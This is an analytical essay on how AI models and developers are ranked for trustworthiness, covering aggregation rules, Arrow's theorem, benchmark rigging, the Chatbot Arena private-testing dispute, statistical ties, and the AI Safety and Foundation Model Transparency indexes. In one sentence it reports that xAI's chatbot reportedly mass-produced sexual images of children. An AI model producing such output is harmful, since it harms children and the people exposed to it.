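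A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Llama-2's perfect score for fairness, for example, offsets its 40.6 for machine ethics. If trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, as NIST holds, ranking models by their lowest score would make more sense. That would put GPT-3.5 first with 47.0, followed by GPT-4 with 41.0 and Llama-2 with 40.6. This rule is rather harsh, since it ignores seven of each model's eight scores. A publisher could compromise by setting a minimum score for each criterion and ranking the models that meet every minimum by their average score.

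### Avoiding a fixed set of weights

A more cautious publisher could decline to choose weights and remove a model only if another does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining models are Pareto optimal. Removing the others should be uncontroversial, because no set of weights would rank them above the models that beat them.

Pareto dominance barely produces a ranking. Seven of the eight DecodingTrust models are Pareto optimal. The exception is Alpaca, which Llama-2 beats on all eight criteria. RedPajama is Pareto optimal because it beats Llama-2 by 3 points on robustness to adversarial demonstrations, even though Llama-2 does at least as well on the other seven criteria and is 62 points better on toxicity.

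The more criteria there are, the easier it is for a model to be Pareto optimal by doing well on just one of them. Steinle averaged TrustLLM's narrower measures within each criterion and found that 11 of 21 models were Pareto optimal. When Steinle also applied the Pareto rule to the narrower measures, all 21 models were Pareto optimal.

Steinle proposes a method called preference sampling instead. A computer draws many random sets of weights, finds the model with the highest weighted sum under each set, and reports the share of draws that each model wins. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The user controls it with one parameter, α, for each criterion, and the average weight of criterion *i* is

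*αᵢ* / Σ*α*.

If every α is 1, all possible sets of weights are equally likely. With three criteria and α values of 5, 3 and 3, the first criterion gets about 45% of the weight on average. Values of 50, 30 and 30 give the same average, but individual draws stay much closer to it. A user can therefore express both a preference and how sure they are about it.

With neutral settings, Llama-2 ranked first in 56.3% of the draws on DecodingTrust. With an emphasis on robustness, GPT-4 ranked first in 81.2%. These figures are more useful than a single total because they show how much the winner depends on the weights. The draws also show how lenient the Pareto rule is, since only four of the seven models it kept ever ranked first, even after 100 million draws.

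If the scores are right, 56.3% of possible weightings favour Llama-2. This is not the probability that Llama-2 is the most trustworthy model. The neutral settings are also not entirely neutral, because a publisher that draws weights for all eight criteria still gives robustness 37.5% of the weight on average.

A model that finishes a close second in a draw also gets no credit. On TrustLLM, the Chinese model ERNIE had the second-highest average of the 21 models, but it won 0.0% of the draws when Steinle used preference sampling throughout. Open Assistant ranked 17th by average but won 9.8%, probably because it was strong on fairness. A buyer with uncertain needs might well be better off with a model that is nearly always second. Steinle acknowledges this problem and also acknowledges that the results depend on which models are on the list. For example, GPT-4 may have won fewer draws on DecodingTrust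 because GPT-3.5 was also on the list.

### Counting wins

Some publishers avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each task. One such measure is the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins, averaged over all the tasks. A win by 1 point counts as much as a win by 30.

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks. On tasks 1 to 3, model A comes first, B second and C third. On tasks 4 and 5, the order is B, C, A.

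| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B on the list | 3 | 2 | — |
| A, B and C on the list | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Without C, A leads by 3 wins to 2. With C, B leads by 7 to 6, although nothing about A or B has changed. B beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three. If C were a weaker version of B from the same developer, that developer could take first place from A just by releasing C.

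This also happens with real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on high school world history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as mean win rate. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

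Other voting rules are more stable when systems are added. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two random systems from GLUE, an older language benchmark, and added the rest one at a time. Under Borda count, which gives the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties, the additions changed the order of the original pair about 8 times on average. Under Copeland's rule, which ranks each system by how many rivals it beats and how many beat it on most tasks, the order changed 2.8 times on average. Under a plain average of scores it never changed, because a system's average doesn't depend on the other systems.

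### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. To apply his theorem here, we treat each criterion as a voter who ranks the models. If there are at least three models and at least two criteria, no rule that works only from these rankings can meet all five of the following conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
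- It always produces a complete and consistent order. It compares every pair of models, with ties allowed, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If every criterion puts A above B, so does the final order.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No criterion is a dictator, meaning one whose every strict preference between two models becomes the final order whatever the other criteria say.

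Mean win rate breaks the independence condition. A majority vote between each pair of models satisfies it, but its results can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the DecodingTrust table, Llama-2 beats GPT-3.5 on five criteria to three, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on six to two. A consistent order would therefore put Llama-2 above GPT-4, but they tie at four each. Averaging the three robustness measures into one criterion breaks the tie and gives the order Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4. So the way the criteria are grouped can determine whether a consistent order exists.

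The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. But anyone using one has to assume that points of privacy and points of robustness are comparable, and somebody has to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested the stability of both kinds of ranking. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the order of the models differs from task to task, and its sensitivity by how far the final order can move after a change that keeps the models in the same order on each task. They added weaker models to test rankings by win rate, and replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with random ones to test rankings by average.

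More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For averages, the Pearson correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on the measure of movement in the ranking. For win rates, it was 0.61 or 0.50. In more than half of the eleven benchmarks that used win rates, adding certain weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the places available to it.

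Randomising half of a task's answer key halves the gaps between models on that task, on average, which has the same effect as halving the task's weight. So the result for averages is largely about weights, and it generalises the DecodingTrust example by showing that weights matter more when the criteria disagree more. Trustworthiness rankings combine very different criteria, so they are probably among the less stable rankings. However, Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes, and a typical change would have less effect.

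### When the criteria do allow a consistent order

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real criteria produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns in which majority votes between pairs give a consistent order and meet Arrow's other conditions:

- Single-peaked: someone could line up the models, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each criterion has one best point on the line and the models get worse on either side of it.
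- Group-separable: any set of three or more models contains a group that every criterion puts entirely above or entirely below the others.
- Nearly unanimous: any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

Their results for single-peaked and group-separable rankings require an odd number of criteria, which rules out majority ties when no criterion ranks two models equally.

The questions on human aging give an example of a single-peaked pattern. Of three models, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the original GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The models can be placed on a line with the original GPT-4 in the middle. It beats each of the others on two of the three criteria, so it is a reasonable compromise.

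They checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU, a general knowledge test, using results from Stanford's HELM project. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99.0% of the combinations, compared with 33.1% when the metrics included speed or brevity. Privacy and robustness have less in common than two versions of accuracy do, so the figure for trustworthiness rankings is probably closer to 33.1%.

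A consistent order is still possible when none of the patterns holds. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning tests, only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent order anyway. On another 21, one model beat all the others, though the rest had no consistent order. For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. A buyer could then choose from the shortlist by the criterion that matters most for the job. This seems better than forcing an order that the criteria don't support.

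### Training on the test

When a high rank brings in customers, developers have a reason to improve their rank without improving the model. One way is to train the model on the benchmark's questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and doesn't affect its other scores. The table gives the median number of tasks across all the models on each benchmark.

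| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority vote between pairs | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Averages are easier to rig than win counts because a large gain on one weak subject can make up for small deficits everywhere else. In the DecodingTrust table, a perfect toxicity score alone would raise GPT-4's average from 69.2 to 76.6 and move it from third place to first. If we instead count how often each of the three models beats another on a subject, the same change only produces a three-way tie, with eight wins each.

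These medians describe a typical model, and a model already near the top needs less help. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under an average by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under mean win rate. With only 22 models, both percentages are very uncertain. The assumption of perfect scores also overstates the benefit of cheating, since in practice leaked questions may help only a little and can make a model worse at other tasks.

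So a developer can manipulate mean win rate, the rule that is hardest to rig by training, by releasing an extra model. HELM first used mean win rate because its tests had different scales. In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard switched to average scores, partly because the win rate depended on which models were on the list. The switch stopped extra models from changing the order of the others, but it made the ranking easier to rig by training. Hiding the questions, as AILuminate partly does, makes training on the test harder under any rule.

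### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and show the public only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, the original leaderboard of the company now called Arena. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, which don't measure trustworthiness, but any ranker that tests unreleased models could have the same problem.

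Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *βᵢ* and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability

exp(*βᵢ*) / (exp(*βᵢ*) + exp(*βⱼ*)).

The published scores are a rescaled version of the strengths that best fit the votes. They account for how strong each opponent was, which a simple win rate doesn't. But the method relies on the votes being a fair sample, which they aren't if a developer can discard disappointing results.

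Singh and colleagues found that Arena let developers test several model variants privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants over three months shortly before it launched Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested 10 in the same period, and academic labs tested none.

Every score includes some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to include more good luck than average. Suppose a developer submits ten identical variants and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

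To see whether this worked in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had started the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model to users less often than rival models.

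Arena rejected much of the criticism. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, because the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. The paper is inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.

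Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that picks the higher-scoring copy benefits from that error. Arena's argument about new votes is stronger, because the effect of early luck will gradually shrink if voting continues after the release.

New votes don't remove the advantage of finding a variant whose style appeals to voters. Arena sees this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that developers end up pleasing Arena's voters without making better models. Llama 4 offers some evidence for this concern. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was customised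 to appeal to human voters. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address cherry-picking, which hides useful information about how well developers are doing.

The other main complaint was about data. Developers receive the prompts that users send to their models, so those whose models appear more often learn more about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a very high correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard, so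 some benefit is likely, though its size is uncertain.

Arena has since changed several rules. In May 2025 the company, then called LMArena, published a policy under which a score was provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The company also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues reported that it had quietly retired 205 of 243 models. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that had been tested anonymously was preliminary until it had enough new votes. A developer that wanted a score before the public release had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model.

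The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps those rules. It still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, such as to three. Arena has dealt with most of the problem of lucky early scores, but readers still can't tell whether a model was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

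### When to report a tie

Even if nobody games a ranking, chance can decide the order of two similar models. Take the privacy benchmark with 200 harmful requests from the first section, and treat the requests as a random sample. The standard error of a refusal rate *p* on *n* requests is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that refuses 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. A second model that refuses 87% has an interval from about 82% to 92%.

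One simple rule is to call two models tied whenever their intervals overlap. Arena uses a similar rule for the "rank spread" it has published next to each model's rank since November 2025 (Arena, 2025). The best rank a model could have is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

Checking whether intervals overlap is often too cautious a test when all the models answer the same questions. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests for agents from records of real use, compared nine models on 107 small benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% (interval 28.7% to 38.2%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3% (24.8% to 34.0%). The intervals overlap a lot, and by Arena's formula any of the top five models could be first. But when the researchers redrew the 107 benchmarks at random 5,000 times, Claude came first in 99.9% of the draws. A hard set of benchmarks lowers both models'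 scores, so the gap between them varies less than either score does.

The publisher should therefore calculate an interval for the gap itself. Suppose the model with 90% refuses six requests that its rival answers, and they agree on the other 194. The interval for the 3-point gap is roughly 0.6 to 5.4, so the difference is probably real. If the first model instead refuses ten requests that the rival answers, and the rival refuses four that the first model answers, the gap is still 3 points. But the interval is about −0.6 to 6.6, so the publisher should report a tie.

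No fixed margin works for every test. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applied one method to four benchmarks. The method could determine every model's rank on MMLU-Pro, but not which of two models came first on ACEBench.

Long lists also produce more false differences. An index of 56 models, like the one from Artificial Analysis, has 1,540 pairs to compare. If all 56 models were equally good and the publisher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about 77 pairs would seem to differ by chance. The publisher therefore needs a stricter threshold.

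Ties don't always divide models into separate groups. Model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. A range of possible ranks for each model can show this overlap, which a single shared rank would hide. In *TraceDance*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's range was 2 to 4, and the next three models each had a range of 2 to 5.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also prefers rank intervals to score intervals, but it covers only one benchmark and leaves combining several to future work. Trustworthiness rankings nearly always combine several, and adding more questions to each test won't settle how much weight each test deserves. A publisher should therefore also report a tie if two models swap places under weights that reasonable buyers might choose. On a list for the general public, the three DecodingTrust models might then have to share first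 place. A buyer who has already decided to give robustness 20% of the weight could still put Llama-2 first.

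## Grading developers instead of models

Graders have to study an AI company itself to learn whether it would fire an engineer for reporting a danger, or which publishers it paid for training data. Even carefully combined test scores can't show such things.

Two indexes rate leading developers. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades each company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores each company by how many of 100 pieces of information it has made public.

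### What graders can learn about a company

For example, a written policy is only part of the evidence on whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses three indicators: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and whether employees seem able to speak up in practice. In July 2026, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

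A company that publishes nothing is harder to grade, because it might have bad practices or might just be secretive. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it is difficult to tell which. It also can't verify individual companies' claims, so it assumes that their official reports are true. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported. The lack of reports is weak evidence in a company's favour, since employees who are afraid to speak up are unlikely to report retaliation either.

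The index doesn't grade some practices because there is too little evidence about them. For instance, companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the index instead covers how they assess cybersecurity risks.

### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five of the companies answered it. It then gave the evidence and survey answers to seven outside reviewers.

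Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
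|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
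| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers how companies test for dangerous capabilities, and safety frameworks are their published rules for managing severe risks. Existential safety covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The current harms domain includes results from HELM Safety and TrustLLM, so a developer's grade partly depends on the same benchmarks people use to rank models and has the same weaknesses.

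Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators, like governance, or ten, like information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, a governance indicator would count for 4.2% of the total and an information-sharing indicator for 1.7%. But the institute sets no weights within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much whistleblowing counted, or whether it counted equally for Meta and OpenAI.

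There is a decent case for this discretion, since it lets an expert treat one terrible failure as decisive. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children. Under a fixed formula, good privacy and watermarking scores might have offset that. With discretion, however, readers can't reproduce the result or see how far the reviewers disagreed.

Their disagreement could easily affect close rankings. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade from C to B, the domain average rises by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04, which would take Anthropic from 2.66 to 2.70. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, so it is best to treat them as tied. Six of the eight reviewers from December 2025 stayed for July 2026 and one new reviewer joined, so a small change in a company's score between editions may come from the change in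 reviewers rather than from the company.

### Weaker promises and a better grade

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models came close to specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also focused on this finding. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider a pause depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too.

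One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to B- in July. The reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of the nine, with definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews of its risk reports. The improvement may be very small, since letter grades don't show the underlying numbers. But because a single grade covers both how thorough a framework is and how firmly it binds the company, a company can withdraw its most important promise and still raise its grade by making the rest of the framework more thorough.

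### How 2.66 became a C+

On the institute's scale, a B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B-, but the institute published it as a C+. The institute's description of its method doesn't state a rounding rule, but all nine grades fit rounding down to the highest grade whose value the company's score has reached. So do all 15 overall grades in the December 2025 edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

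Rounding to the nearest grade would have changed six of the nine:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute emphasised that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, one each from the US, China and Europe. Both findings depend on how it rounded the grades. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B- and only Mistral would have failed.

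Rounding down is an acceptable convention that many exams use, but readers need to know about it because it makes tiny changes look meaningful. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The institute seems to have overlooked this change in one place, since the full report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text above it.

### An advocacy group as examiner

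The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the institute's own project, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Cumming (2025) reported for the institute, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that the chief executive of Z.ai signed the statement. Another indicator records whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Companies can therefore earn credit for cooperating with the organisation that grades them.

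The choice of reviewers raises a similar concern. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its worries. Reviewers who expected AI to go well might have graded the same evidence more generously or treated some of it as irrelevant.

The Future of Life Institute replies that it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it leaves the grading to them. It says the domains echo principles in the EU's code of practice for AI and in a voluntary G7 process. It concedes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk, but defends including it by saying that prominent researchers consider planning for it urgent. It acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

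This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bias towards a particular company, but it doesn't really address the charge of a shared outlook, because people with no financial ties to any developer can still all agree with each other.

Existential safety, the most disputed domain, lowers the industry's scores but has almost no effect on the companies' ranking. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. If its D+ in existential safety means a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, the other five add up to between 14.26 and 14.66 and average about 2.9, which would be a B- even with rounding down. The same calculation for the other companies leaves the order of all nine unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places.

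Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls that suit them. This objection has some force where the index relies on tests of the model's behaviour, but much less where Mistral got an F for having no published safety framework, since a company that releases a model's weights can still publish its rules for managing risk.

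Comparing companies across countries is difficult too. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because the government tells them what to do. The institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules alongside the evidence, and reviewers must decide how much credit a company deserves for following the law. They gave Z.ai a little credit but noted that its rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own leadership.

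### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), relies much less on judgement. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator a company satisfied. Of these indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

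Companies earn points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. One indicator covers how much a company pays the workers who produce its training data, where they live and what protections they have. A company that disclosed that it paid them badly would score higher on this indicator than one that paid them well but didn't disclose it.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. The team wrote reports for six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the humans had found on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people had to check everything it returned.

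Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, and they agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies then had a chance to respond. On average, they clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. This chance to respond brings the index closer than most rankings to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a developer can explain itself before its score is final, although it can decline to.

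| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers |
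| xAI | 14 | Researchers |

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the rest, partly because they could reveal things no outsider would have found and partly because secretive companies are less likely to take part. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as released code or terms of use, where who writes the report should make little difference. Companies that wrote their own reports still did better, with 4.6 points against 3.5.

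The big developers scored close together in the middle of the ranking, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. All five belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but the researchers found no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose.

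The detailed scores fit this explanation fairly well. The big companies do best on topics such as usage policies, which they can publish with little downside. They do worse on training data, where a full answer might help competitors or people suing over copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model.

IBM scored all 34, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know where a model's data came from before they build on it, and it said the model cost about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on its best model may feel it has more to lose from disclosure. IBM also formatted almost every answer like the researchers' examples, so some of its lead may come from taking the exercise seriously.

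### How much of the decline is real

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the latest change as a decline in transparency but cautioned that the criteria had changed. Much of the 17-point drop has causes other than developers becoming less transparent.

The overall average fell between the 2024 and 2025 editions partly because the companies graded were different. Nine companies were in both editions, and judging by their individual changes, their average fell by only 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

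The indicators also got harder. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for a vague account of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for, so a company could lose that point without becoming more secretive. Even with the harder indicators, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16.

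The way the researchers gathered information may also have lowered some scores. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write the ones for Anthropic and Mistral. This probably contributed to Mistral's fall from 55 to 18. The change in Mistral's flagship from an open-weight model in 2024 to a closed one in 2025 also contributed.

To find declines in transparency that these changes can't explain, Wan and colleagues compared what the same companies disclosed on the same subjects. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report describing which behaviours it allowed and restricted in Llama 2, but it published neither a technical report nor such a description for Llama 4. Some companies did become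 more secretive, though the 17-point drop greatly overstates how much.

### Getting companies to disclose more

The 2024 edition offers the best evidence that grading can change what developers do. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which included new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Every company in both editions published something new. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha about half of their points.

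Without a comparison group, we can't know how much of this the companies would have published anyway. But they put it in reports that they wrote for the index, so the request must have been a large part of the reason. The new information ranged from modest clarifications, such as several companies' statements that they didn't use human labour to create training data, to more substantial disclosures, such as how much computing power companies had used. The companies responded to the index much as head teachers responded to published inspections in Bovens's example.

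The effect may not last. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions from training its model, but it didn't in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. One company that refused said such transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, though the three top-ranked companies all sell to other businesses.

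There is less evidence that the AI Safety Index has changed anything. The Future of Life Institute wants it to put reputational pressure on companies, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was affecting internal discussions. He cited the fact that more than half of the companies had answered it. But five of eight companies had answered in December, and five of nine did in July, when Meta took part and xAI dropped out.

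### Why the two indexes disagree

Both indexes published results in December 2025, and seven companies were in both. The table gives each company's score, with its place among the seven in brackets.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | Difference in place, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 46 (1st) | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 35 (3rd) | 1 |
| Google | 2.08 (3rd) | 41 (2nd) | 1 |
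| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 14 (7th) | 9 |
| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 31 (5th) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (6th) | 32 (4th) | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (7th) | 26 (6th) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.71.

Two random rankings of seven companies would agree at least this closely only about 4% of the time, so the indexes probably have something in common. This is unsurprising, since both give credit for publishing things like system prompts and whistleblowing policies.

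But nearly all the agreement is about the top three. Among the other four companies, the correlation is −0.4. Four companies are too few for that figure to mean much, and their AI Safety Index scores are all within 0.19 of each other, so their order in that index is nearly arbitrary. Without xAI, the correlation for the other six is 0.89.

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared such ratings from six agencies. Using scores rather than ranks, they found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the two AI indexes, slightly higher than for any pair of agencies. This is weak evidence of agreement, though, because the comparison covers only seven companies, and three of them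 are well ahead in one of the indexes.

The study split the agencies' disagreement into three sources. Differences in measurement, meaning which indicators a rater uses for the same criterion, accounted for 56% of it. Differences in scope, meaning which criteria a rater includes, accounted for 38%, and differences in weight, meaning how much each criterion counts, accounted for only 6%. So even if the agencies had agreed on which criteria to include and how much each one counted, they would still have disagreed a lot about how well each company was doing.

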